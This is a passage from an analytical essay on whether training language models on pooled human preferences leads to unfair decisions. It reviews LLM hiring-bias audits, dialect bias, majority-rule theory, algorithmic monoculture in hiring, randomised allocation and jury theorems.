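A small gap between groups can hide a larger number of decisions that depended on the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White-coded name in 953 of them and the Black-coded name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, which produces the 2.12-point gap. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Many of these cancelled out, because the model favoured the White-coded name in roughly 1,460 pairs and the Black-coded name in 2,180. Even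 the most consistent of the later models gave different answers in 547 pairs. An applicant who loses an interview because of their name has grounds for complaint, even if an applicant from the other group also lost one because of theirs.

Whether gaps of this size breach the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the model is. A gap of 2.12 points breaches it only if the model advances fewer than 10.6% of White-coded applicants. The human employers in the 2004 study called back so few people that, with a gap of about 3 points, the callback rate for Black-coded applicants was two-thirds of the rate for White-coded applicants.

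#### Did training reverse the gap?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, the stages that follow learning to predict text, first pushed models towards favouring minority applicants and later towards neutrality. They did not test this by comparing the same model before and after post-training. They compared finished models, which also differ in size and in the text they learned from. Only one of these models, GPT-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023, so their account of what came before the reversal depends entirely on it. Two Llama models released within months of each other also behaved quite differently, favouring Black-coded names by 3.01 and 0.16 points. Even if post-training were shown to have caused the changes, this would not show that raters' preferences were responsible, because post-training can also include written principles and AI feedback.

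The later models showed gaps, but not against Black applicants, who belong to a statistical minority in the United States. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that outvoting a minority makes models treat its members worse. It doesn't prove that Black raters had an equal say, because nobody outside the companies knows who the raters were. Most raters, whatever their own race, may have preferred answers that avoided any appearance of discrimination, and a majority's preferences can favour a minority.

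### What other audits find

Audits with different designs mostly find differences in the same direction. Knowledge at Wharton summarises one in which Prasanna Tambe and colleagues gave application materials, including interview transcripts, to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women and people of colour slightly higher than White men, often by just a few percentage points. The result held when the researchers reworded the instructions and when they left out the transcripts.

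The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 professions, then swapped the male and female names and asked again. The models chose the female-named candidate 56.9% of the time, a lead of almost 14 points. But when they rated the same CVs one at a time on a scale from 1 to 10, the difference was negligible. A forced choice can magnify a slight preference, since a model that rates two candidates almost equally still has to reject one. An employer could therefore get a much larger gap from a tool that compares applicants than from one that scores them separately, even if both use the same model.

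Rozado also found that most models favoured whichever candidate came first in the request. If the order is random, this bias harms no particular group, so comparing group averages would miss it, but a candidate's place in the order is still a poor reason to reject them.

#### Equal treatment and accurate judgment

When two applications are identical, choosing either one is not a mistake about merit. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, added pairs with a correct answer. Using real job descriptions, they made stronger and weaker versions of a résumé by adding or removing one to three relevant qualifications. They also created equally qualified pairs that differed only in wording and in signs of race or gender. The nine models they tested could pick one candidate or decline to choose.

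Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of unequal pairs on average. Llama-3.3-70B did so in at most half of the pairs that differed by a single qualification, mainly because it declined to choose. When one candidate was better, the models made mistakes in favour of each demographic group at similar rates. But the rates differed when the candidates were equally qualified. If the résumés stated race or gender explicitly, for example through an award from a professional association, models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

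When Castleman and colleagues removed the option to decline, models generally chose White men least often, although GPT-5's choices were nearly even. The pattern was weaker or reversed for a sales job that required German, so an employer cannot assume that an audit of one job applies to others. The researchers suspect that post-training meant to remove bias has overcorrected for it, but they did not test this.

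Their results give employers a reason to measure accuracy and fairness separately. A model that always found the better candidate could still break every tie against the same group, while choosing at random would treat every group equally but be useless for hiring.

#### Differences that come from qualifications

Tests with identical résumés remove the differences in education and experience that exist between real groups of applicants, so they can miss unfairness that arises from those differences. A model could treat every matched pair alike and still disadvantage women overall by giving heavy weight to uninterrupted experience.

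Yu and colleagues addressed this by creating 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using US population statistics to preserve the usual relationships between gender, race, age, education and experience. Models scored each résumé from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided the effect of gender or race on the score into three parts:

total effect = effect through qualifications + effect through names and addresses + direct effect

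Under their reading of US law, an employer may be able to defend the part of the effect that comes through qualifications, but not the part that comes through names and addresses. Separating the two parts also reveals effects that offset each other. Suppose a model directly gives women two extra points, but its emphasis on years of experience lowers their scores by two points on average. The total effect is zero, so gender would appear to make no difference in a comparison of average scores. Yu and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects cancelled out in 6 of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and characteristic that they examined.

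They also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumés did not state gender or race and had no photo. They conclude that deleting such information does not prevent discrimination, because models can infer it from what remains. The résumés reveal gender mainly through the applicant's name, and the researchers had to group rare categories to make their estimates. Some of the "direct" effect may therefore be an effect of names, which the employer would also struggle to defend.

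### Dialect

A person's dialect, like their name, can suggest their background. In a 2024 *Nature* study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and in Standardized American English. They asked the models about the writers without stating their race. The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models convicted these speakers about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for speakers of the standard variety, and more often sentenced them to death for murder.

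Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures are now historical, but the study's findings about human feedback remain relevant. Models trained with human feedback made more positive statements about Black people when race was mentioned openly, but their prejudice against the dialect remained. Training had changed the behaviour that raters could easily recognise as racist, but not this less visible form.

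The newer hiring audits do not show whether this is still true, because they signal race or gender through names, pronouns, photographs, addresses and awards, and their résumés are written in standard professional English. A model could pass all of them and still mark down an applicant whose cover letter or recorded interview contained features of African American English. Repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with dialect in place of names would test this on current models.

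### An experiment on equal say

The audits measure how models treat applicants but not whose preferences shaped the models. Gopinadh and colleagues studied the influence of different preferences by simulating 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, another detailed answers, and the third a technical, formal style. The raters made 971 comparisons of answers to 20 requests.

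The researchers trained one reward model on the pooled comparisons. As an alternative, they used an algorithm to sort the comparisons into three clusters, without information about which group each rater belonged to, and trained a separate reward model on each cluster. They measured how often each method matched the choices of raters left out of the training data. The table uses the paper's labels for the groups.

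| Group | One pooled reward model | Three separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst served | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets majorities dominate and neglects minorities. But all three groups had 20 members, so there was no majority, and the experiment cannot show that a group's size determines how well training serves it. At most, the groups labelled as minorities were reward minorities. To test the effect of group size, the researchers would have had to change the sizes, for example from 20–20–20 to 40–10–10, and check whether the pooled model changed accordingly.

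Another problem is that the pooled model's overall accuracy was 46.9%, while random guessing between the two answers in each comparison would get about 50%. Disagreement between the groups cannot by itself explain this, because a model that learned which answer most raters preferred would be right at least half the time. The pooled model had therefore failed to learn even the majority's choices, which makes it a poor stand-in for the reward models that companies use. The 21-point gain over it is little evidence of how much separate reward models would improve on a competent pooled one.

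The experiment is also too small to measure the gap precisely. A quarter of the raters were set aside for testing, which gives roughly 240 test comparisons, or about 80 per group if the groups were evenly represented. Each group's accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 5 points, so the fall in the gap from 15.9 to 9.6 points could easily be due to chance.

Gopinadh and colleagues describe the setting as noise-free, although they programmed the raters to follow their group's preference only 80% to 85% of the time. They reasonably argue that a single reward model cannot satisfy people who want opposite things, which the earlier analysis of pooling showed without simulation. However, the raters disagreed only about length and style, and the models made no decisions about anyone. They also warn that biased reward models could compound inequities when AI systems act over many steps,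 but their experiment does not test this.

### What would connect the two

To show that pooling preferences causes unfair decisions about third parties, researchers would have to change who influences a model and then measure how it treats applicants. They could recruit raters from groups that disagree about how to assess people, not just about how long an answer should be. They would train several versions of the same starting model, keeping the number of comparisons the same but varying each group's share, and add a version that gives each group its own reward model. All the versions would judge the same applications, including matched pairs and pairs in which one candidate is clearly better.

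If pooling raters' preferences caused the unequal treatment, a group's applicants should fare worse as the group's share of the feedback fell, and better when its preferences were protected separately. Researchers would also need to test the starting model before training it on the feedback, because any bias it already had could not have come from the raters. They would need to train each version several times, since the gaps in recent audits are often only 1 to 3 points and two runs on the same data may differ by that much.

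None of the studies discussed here both varied the raters and measured how the resulting models judged people. Ali and colleagues come closest on the training side, since they varied whose feedback their models learned from but did not ask those models to judge anyone. Gao and colleagues, Castleman and colleagues, and Rozado measured judgments of applicants but could not vary the raters. Gopinadh and colleagues compared pooled with separate training, using simulated raters whose preferences had nothing to do with hiring.

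Unequal say could still plausibly lead to unequal treatment. Raters who speak African American English might notice when a model describes a competent applicant as careless for writing in that dialect, while other raters might not. If the first group supplied only 5% of the comparisons, their objections might barely affect the reward model. But the same harm could arise if every rater missed the problem, and a developer could address it by testing for dialect bias directly, without changing anyone's influence on training.

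The hiring cases therefore give developers a strong reason to audit decisions, but so far only a hypothesis about whose preferences they should train on. Raters and users may still be entitled to an equal say, but the argument for that has to rest on what they lose when training overrides their preferences, not on what happens to job applicants.

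## When the same people are outvoted every time

When people disagree and only one answer can be chosen, some of them will not get the answer they prefer. The fourth premise, that overriding a group's preferences is unfair, therefore needs a reason why the larger side should not get its way.

### The case for majority rule

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Each person votes for one option, the other, or neither, and the rule turns these votes into a win for one option or a tie. Hansen (2009), in lecture slides with the same title, gives, for each condition, a rule that breaks only that condition.

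| Condition | Requirement | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Every set of votes has exactly one result | Adopt both options when the votes are level |
| Egalitarian | It makes no difference who cast which vote | Count one person's vote twice |
| Neutral | If everyone switches sides, the result switches too | Require two-thirds support for one of the options |
| Positively responsive | If an option is tied or ahead and one person moves towards it, it wins | Require unanimity |

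The proof starts from the fact that only the number of votes on each side matters under an egalitarian rule. Suppose the numbers are equal and the rule picks option X over option Y. If everyone switches sides, neutrality requires the rule to pick Y, but the numbers are the same as before, so it must still pick X. This contradiction means that equal numbers must produce a tie. Responsiveness then gives the win to whichever side gains an extra vote.

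The pensioners in the parking-permit example lost by 55 to 45 under a rule that meets all four conditions, so they cannot complain about how the developer counted that vote.

But May's theorem takes no account of how much people need an option, so it doesn't address the needs of the poorer students in the Pell Grant example. It also covers only two options. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Hansen quotes, pointed out that with more options several rules meet the conditions, including Borda count. The first condition also excludes rules that use chance, because the same votes must always produce the same result. If the developer drew one person's vote at random and followed it, the rule would fail only this condition. It would treat all voters alike and both options alike, and each extra supporter would improve an option's chances.

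Another defence of majority rule is that people who lose on one question will win on others. Whether they do depends on who votes with whom on each question.

### Losing once and losing ten times

Suppose a population votes on ten questions and splits 70 to 30 on each. If people's opinions on one question are unrelated to their opinions on the others, each person can expect to win about seven votes, and the chance of losing all ten is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about six in a million. But if the same 30% are in the minority on every question, they lose all ten votes.

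| Rule and voting pattern | Wins for someone in the 70% | Wins for someone in the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, sides change each time | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Majority rule, same sides each time | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Random vote decides, same sides each time | 7 | 3 | 5.8 |

The first row describes an average person, since nobody is permanently in either camp. Average satisfaction is the same in the first two rows, so a developer who checks only how often a model agrees with raters overall would get 70% in both cases and could not tell them apart.

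A persistent minority is a group that loses most of the votes that matter to it. The entry on democracy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it more strictly, as a group that always loses, and gives indigenous peoples living within larger societies as an example. The majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well but have a different idea of what good treatment is. Members of the minority still lose the chance to correct other people's biases and to live in a world that makes sense to them.

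The philosopher Thomas Christiano explains why this is unfair as well as unpleasant. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he argues that people who disagree about justice can still visibly treat one another as equals by giving each person an equal say. A majority's decisions have authority because they express this equality. According to the encyclopedia entry, which draws on his work, a group that never wins is publicly treated as inferior, so the majority loses at least some of its authority over that group. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, similarly argues that majority rule conflicts with political equality because it doesn't account for the power people gain from belonging to a larger group. As a practical response, the legal scholar Lani Guinier proposed in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994) that a fixed majority should take turns with the minority.

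These theories about political communities apply only partly to language models. A state's laws bind everyone in it, but a user who dislikes one model can often try another. Christiano also considers equal votes especially suitable when people have roughly equal stakes. Paid raters may have almost no stake in the answers they compare, and the people those answers affect may not be raters. The theories fit best when people cannot avoid a model, for example because a public service or most employers in an industry rely on it.

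It is also unclear how many persistent minorities exist among raters. Age, gender and ethnicity explain little of the variation in safety ratings, so most demographic groups probably do not vote as blocs. A small religious community could still agree with everyone else about most answers and be outvoted on the few that concern its faith. Researchers could look for persistent minorities in the Community Alignment dataset by counting how often each person was outvoted and comparing the counts with those expected by chance.

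#### One lost vote, applied many times

A group that is outvoted once can lose many decisions if they are all made with the same model. In the earlier example, 51% of raters would reject an applicant with a gap in employment. If ten employers each gave the application to a different reviewer, chosen at random from the same population, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.51 to the power of 10, or about 0.1%. If all ten employers use one model that always follows the majority, all ten will reject the applicant.

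In this case there was only one vote. The applicant may not have taken part in it and has no later vote to win. The defence that losers win on other questions therefore fails for a widely used model, even when no group of raters loses persistently.

### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when employers share a system. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

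Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommended or rejected each applicant. On average, it rejected 41.8% of applications, and Bommasani and colleagues think employers were unlikely to consider those further. The company stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days.

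#### Rejected everywhere

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. As a rough comparison, if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have received none. In a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues found that more people were rejected everywhere than independence would produce, however many positions they applied for.

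The headline figure is that 4% of people who applied for ten positions were turned down for all of them. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so 4% is about 20 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it is based on nearly 36,000 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so their results cannot show repeated rejection.

To find out whether applying for more jobs would help, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. All 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 models. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers also simulated applications to a plausible range of positions. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

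The shared vendor's contribution to the excess is harder to determine. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten unconnected employers would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with the 2022 experiment at 108 large American companies, where rejections closely matched what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. But that experiment's designers used fictional applicants and made their résumés about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that could lead separate employers to agree. The comparison therefore makes the shared vendor a plausible cause but does not show how large its effect is.

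#### Adverse impact

The researchers also applied the four-fifths rule to each position, and counted a gap only if it was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
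| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most successful group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These gaps disappear when all the positions are combined. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of White applicants', a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers also combined positions and found no problem. The company also tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

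About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the analysis left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did, so the true number of affected applications may be higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, goes beyond the data when it describes these tools as increasing racial bias, because the study has no record of how the same employers would have chosen without them.

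#### What this means for language models

The models in this software learned to pick out people who played the games like an employer's existing staff. They were not language models. No raters compared answers to train them, and no reward model pooled raters' choices. The study is evidence about the effects of a shared system, but not about whether training on human feedback makes those effects better or worse.

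*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, hypothesizes that systems with shared components are more likely to fail the same people. Two employers using the same language model share more than two pymetrics clients usually did, since pymetrics normally trained a separate model for each client. But employers can give a language model different instructions, and it may answer the same request differently on different occasions. Nobody has yet published a comparable record of one language model's decisions across many employers.

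### Do more people lose out?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the claim that more people are excluded when firms share an algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of the same 100 candidates, ten candidates are left without a job whether the firms share one ranking or each use their own. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second firm hires the runner-up, who is now the highest-ranked candidate available.

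Using different algorithms does not guarantee that different people lose each time, either. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its top choice, so A and C get jobs and B does not, despite coming second on both lists. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire the same two people and B loses again.

This is a good reply to the claim that a shared system must increase unemployment. A rejection in the pymetrics data means that an applicant failed a screening stage, and someone else presumably passed instead. But the reply assumes a fixed number of places, and many of a language model's decisions have no such limit. When a model refuses to help one user, no place opens up for another. If a hundred companies build their services on a model that wrongly refuses questions about a minority's religious practices, more people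 go without help than if the companies had used models with different faults.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, accept that an employer who rejects a good candidate for a silly reason has not wronged that person, provided that the reason is not something like race. Employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. But if most employers use the same faulty test, they argue, a candidate who fails it loses access to a whole area of life. That exclusion requires a justification, which a test that doesn't even serve the employers' purposes cannot provide.

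### Spreading the losses by chance

Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. The models are equally accurate, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If ten employers all use the second, Alice receives ten rejections. If each employer picks a model at random, the chance that she receives ten falls to one in 1,024. The expected number of mistakes stays the same, but they are usually split between Alice and Juan.

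One objection is that two identical applicants could get different results. Creel and Hellman reply that treating like cases alike can mean two things. It may mean applying a rule consistently, which an employer can do with a lottery by entering everyone in the same draw. Or it may mean that the rule should recognise everyone who is equally good at the job, in which case failing to do so is inefficient but wrongs nobody.

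The second half of this reply overlooks that a person turned down for a job they were equally qualified for has lost something, whether or not the employer was inefficient. A better answer is that scarcity sometimes makes different results unavoidable. If two identical nurses apply for one post, one will be rejected under any rule. A lottery at least gives them equal chances, whereas a model that breaks every tie the same way may always favour the same kind of person. If there are posts for both nurses, the objection succeeds, and rejecting one by chance is arbitrary.

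#### Unequal claims

Most applicants are not identical. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) extends the argument to them using the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason why someone is owed a good as a matter of fairness. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 51% and 49%. On Broome's view, such a small difference should not leave the second patient with no chance of getting it. He favours a lottery in which people with stronger claims get better odds.

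If one patient has a 99% chance of survival and the other has a 1% chance, the same lottery occasionally gives the kidney to the patient who will almost certainly die even with it. Jain and colleagues credit this kind of objection to the philosopher Brad Hooker and respond by proposing a partial lottery. With 200 applicants and 50 places, for example, the 25 strongest applicants get places outright and the next 50 enter a weighted draw for the other 25. In simulations of this design, the average quality of the people selected fell by about 2%. With at least three decision-makers, the number of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%.

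Part of that loss may not be real, because predictions near the cut-off are often poor. Jain and colleagues tested their method on Swiss records of unemployed people, trying to predict who would still be out of work a year later. Only 63.3% of the quarter whom the models ranked highest were still out of work by then. Randomising half of the places near the cut-off reduced this success rate by 0.8%.

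Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when one person has a stronger claim to a good than the others. They suggest it may instead require giving the good to that person, and note that Broome offers little argument against this. They add that a badly weighted lottery can be worse than none. If one job candidate deserves a 90% chance and another 10%, hiring the first for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

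Both sides can accept a lottery among applicants whom an employer cannot reliably tell apart, but each employer has to hold its own draw. If a vendor drew once and stored the result, as pymetrics stored game scores, an applicant who lost that draw would lose at every employer that used the vendor.

#### Where chance is out of place

Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice because a court must decide whether each defendant is guilty, and acquitting one does not prevent it from acquitting another. The same reasoning applies to many decisions language models make. Suppose 51% of raters want a model to refuse a dangerous request and 49% want it to help. A model that helped 49% of the time would provide little protection, since a user who asked five times would have about a 97% chance of getting help. If the request is in fact harmless, the model has no reason to refuse anyone.

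Preference matching has a related problem in hiring, because it bases an applicant's odds on the raters' opinions. The lotteries that philosophers defend base the odds on the applicants' claims. If 49% of raters would overlook a gap in employment, that is not a reason to think an applicant with a gap deserves a 49% chance. An employer who is unsure whether the gap matters for the job should find out.

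Choosing at random is easier to justify when raters disagree about taste and the model must give everyone the same answer. In the earlier table, following a randomly chosen vote gives the persistent minority three wins in ten instead of none. But it lowers the average number of wins per person from 7 to 5.8, because members of each group sometimes get the answer the other group prefers. Answers are not scarce like jobs or kidneys, so a model that could tell which answer each user wanted would not need to choose at random.

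## What a decision-maker learns from disagreement

The argument's fifth premise is that overriding the smaller side's preferences makes decisions less informed, because it hides how opinion is divided. This premise concerns what a decision-maker needs to know, so it could be true even if overriding them wrongs nobody.

### When the proportions change the choice

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the claim with the restaurant chain whose customers prefer a vegan dish by 90% to 10% in one case and a spicy meat dish by 80% to 20% in the other. The example doesn't show that the chain needs to know the proportions. The favourite differs between the two cases, so if the dishes are equally profitable, a model that correctly named the favourite would lead the chain to the right dish both times.

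The proportions matter once the chain makes more on one dish than the other. Suppose 1,000 customers a week would buy the new dish if they prefer it, and the chain makes $4 on each vegan dish and $6 on each meat dish.

| Customers who prefer the vegan dish | Favourite | Weekly profit from vegan dish | Weekly profit from meat dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Vegan | $3,600 | $600 |
| 55% | Vegan | $2,200 | $2,700 |
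| 20% | Meat | $800 | $4,800 |

The vegan dish is the better choice only if more than 60% of customers prefer it. A model that reports only the favourite gives the same answer in the first two rows, and in the second row that answer costs the chain $500 a week. The proportions also help the chain decide whether to offer both dishes. If keeping a dish on the menu costs $1,000 a week, a second dish is worth adding at 55–45 but not at 90–10, when only 100 people would buy it.

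However, the proportions have to describe the chain's customers. Raters who compare two pieces of menu advice may never eat at the chain, and they may be judging how well each piece is written. A language model could match its reward model perfectly and still mislead the manager, who would learn more from a survey of customers.

### Reporting a split or acting on it at random

If 55% of customers prefer the vegan dish and 45% prefer the meat dish, a model can tell the manager those percentages, or it can recommend each dish with matching frequency, which is what preference matching aims for. Under the second approach, a manager who asks once gets a single recommendation and cannot tell a 55–45 split from a 90–10 one. Even with 100 separate answers, the manager could estimate the vegan share only to within about 10 points, which is too imprecise to show whether it is above 60%.

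Choosing at random may have other merits, but it doesn't inform anyone, and it also costs money. At a 55–45 split, a chain that followed the random recommendation would earn $2,425 a week on average, compared with $2,700 if it always chose the meat dish. At 90–10, it would earn $3,300 instead of $3,600.

A model that always recommended the same dish could still report the split in preferences accurately if the manager asked for it. Preference collapse in a model's recommendations therefore does not necessarily destroy information about the split. The argument from information supports reporting opinion accurately, but not making recommendations in proportion to it.

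### Disagreements over facts

How useful a report is depends on why people disagree. Sometimes one side is wrong. If the chain's cooks disagree about whether a sauce contains nuts, for example, they can settle it by checking the label.

When nobody can check, a majority may be a good guide. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic reason in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem concerns a majority vote between two options and makes simple assumptions about voters' competence and independence. Suppose there are n voters, where n is odd, and each is right with the same probability p, which is above one-half. If one voter's mistakes make another's no more likely, then

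P(majority is right) = sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. When p is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. On these assumptions, a model that followed the majority of 101 people would be wrong 2% of the time, while one that also gave the minority's answer, in proportion to its share of the votes, would be wrong about 40% of the time.

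The size of the split still shows how confident to be. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 here. A vote of 3 to 2 has a lead of one, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. A vote of 60 to 40 has the same percentages but a lead of 20, so the odds are more than 3,000 to 1. A useful report therefore gives the number of people as well as the percentages. Any disagreement at all can also matter. If one cook in ten thinks the sauce contains nuts, the chain should read the label before serving it.

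Both of Condorcet's assumptions can fail. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right just 2% of the time. The independence assumption fails more often, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". Suppose that on 90% of questions each person is right 70% of the time, but on the other 10% everyone has read the same misleading source and is right only 30% of the time. One person is then right 66% of the time and a majority of three 73% of the time. No crowd, however large, can do better than 90%, because a large crowd gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong. Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's replacement theorem, too, large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

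The two assumptions, that people's mistakes are independent and that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, are also hard to satisfy together, as Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016). For example, people's mistakes may be independent once we know which questions are misleading, but on those questions each person is more likely to be wrong than right. The same could be true of raters who follow the same instructions from a developer or check facts on the same websites. A few dissenting raters may then be the only sign that the shared instructions or websites are wrong.

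### What only a few people know

A minority can also be right because it has knowledge that others lack. Suppose 100 raters judge whether a medicine is safe for people with a rare condition. Five of them have the condition and are right 95% of the time, while the other 95 are right 55% of the time. Of those 95, 60 call the medicine safe and 35 call it unsafe. All five raters with the condition call it unsafe. A majority vote would label the medicine safe by 60 to 40, even though the most accurate raters all disagree.

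The evidence nevertheless favours "unsafe". Each ordinary vote multiplies the odds by 55/45, or about 1.2, so the ordinary raters' lead of 25 votes favours "safe" by about 150 to 1. Each patient's vote multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19, so the five together favour "unsafe" by about 2.5 million to 1. Overall, the odds that the medicine is unsafe are about 16,000 to 1. This calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If all five patients had repeated one claim from the same website, their votes would count as one, and the majority would be the better guide.

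When raters disagree about whether a medicine is safe, a decision-maker needs to know who disagrees and why, which a percentage doesn't show. Reporting that 40% of raters think the medicine is unsafe makes the question look closer than it is, and a model that gave a warning 40% of the time would leave most patients without one. Training on pooled comparisons also discards who disagreed and why, because each comparison records only which answer the rater preferred. A single answer given to everyone could preserve this information better than varied answers would, by saying that most people tolerate the medicine but people with a particular condition have reported harm.

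### Disagreements over values

Some customers may think that no restaurant should serve meat. The jury theorem doesn't apply to their dispute with other customers unless the question has a correct answer that voters tend to find. A manager who wants to know how many people would stay away still needs to know what share of customers hold each view, and ideally how strongly they hold it. But two managers with the same figures could reasonably make different choices if one wants to please as many customers as possible and the other wants to avoid badly offending anyone.

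In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested whether language models leave that choice to the people concerned. In one test case, two people rate five options from 0 to 10.

| Option | First person | Second person | Total | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Choosing the option with the highest total rating gives C, but choosing the option that is best for whoever ends up less satisfied gives D. Du prepared 1,200 cases in which the two rules give different options, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings. Du tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on every case under three sets of instructions.

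When the request didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the user kept that choice, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended an option once and the other two models never did. All three nearly always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to decide. The request in this second condition told the models to consult the user if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices, so the result shows that models can leave the decision to the user, but not that they do so unprompted.

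The choice of rule also varied between models. With random ratings and no instruction about the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total in 95.5% of its recommendations, Qwen in 59.2% and Claude in 43.9%. With film ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol's figure fell to 55.6%. All three models made no errors when Du told them which rule to apply, so inability does not explain these differences. Repeating an identical request changed the selected option in 8% to 20% of cases. Two people who ask a model where to eat could therefore get a recommendation that favours one of them without learning that another reasonable rule would have favoured the other. Du tested only pairs with numerical ratings, so results might differ for larger groups or for people who describe their wishes in words.

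### Dividing things fairly

Rules for sharing resources differ in similar ways. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three items, which one person values at 45, 20 and 35 and another at 35, 40 and 25. An item may go to nobody.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Values received | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal benefit |
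| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | Most for the worse-off person |
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | Highest total |

One study took ten problems from a 2007 experiment with human subjects and asked four models for the fairest division, 100 times per problem. People favoured equal benefit much more than the models did. In a problem with exactly one perfectly equal division, 32.6% of people proposed it, compared with one of GPT-4o's 100 answers and none from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 or Gemini 1.5 Pro. In another problem, where a sum of money could be used to even out the benefits, 55.1% of people made them perfectly equal, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none from the other two models.

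Part of the gap came from the difficulty of finding an equal division. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of four or five divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it. A manager could therefore get different advice from the same model by asking it to pick a plan rather than draw one up. Developers have since replaced all four models.

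In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested some newer language models in the position of a recipient. Each scenario divides ten items of treasure among four pirates, one of whom is the participant. Depending on the version, participants say whether their share is acceptable or whether they would like to swap it for someone else's. The researchers gave each model the same sequences of questions that 150 people had answered, for a total of 1,500 answers.

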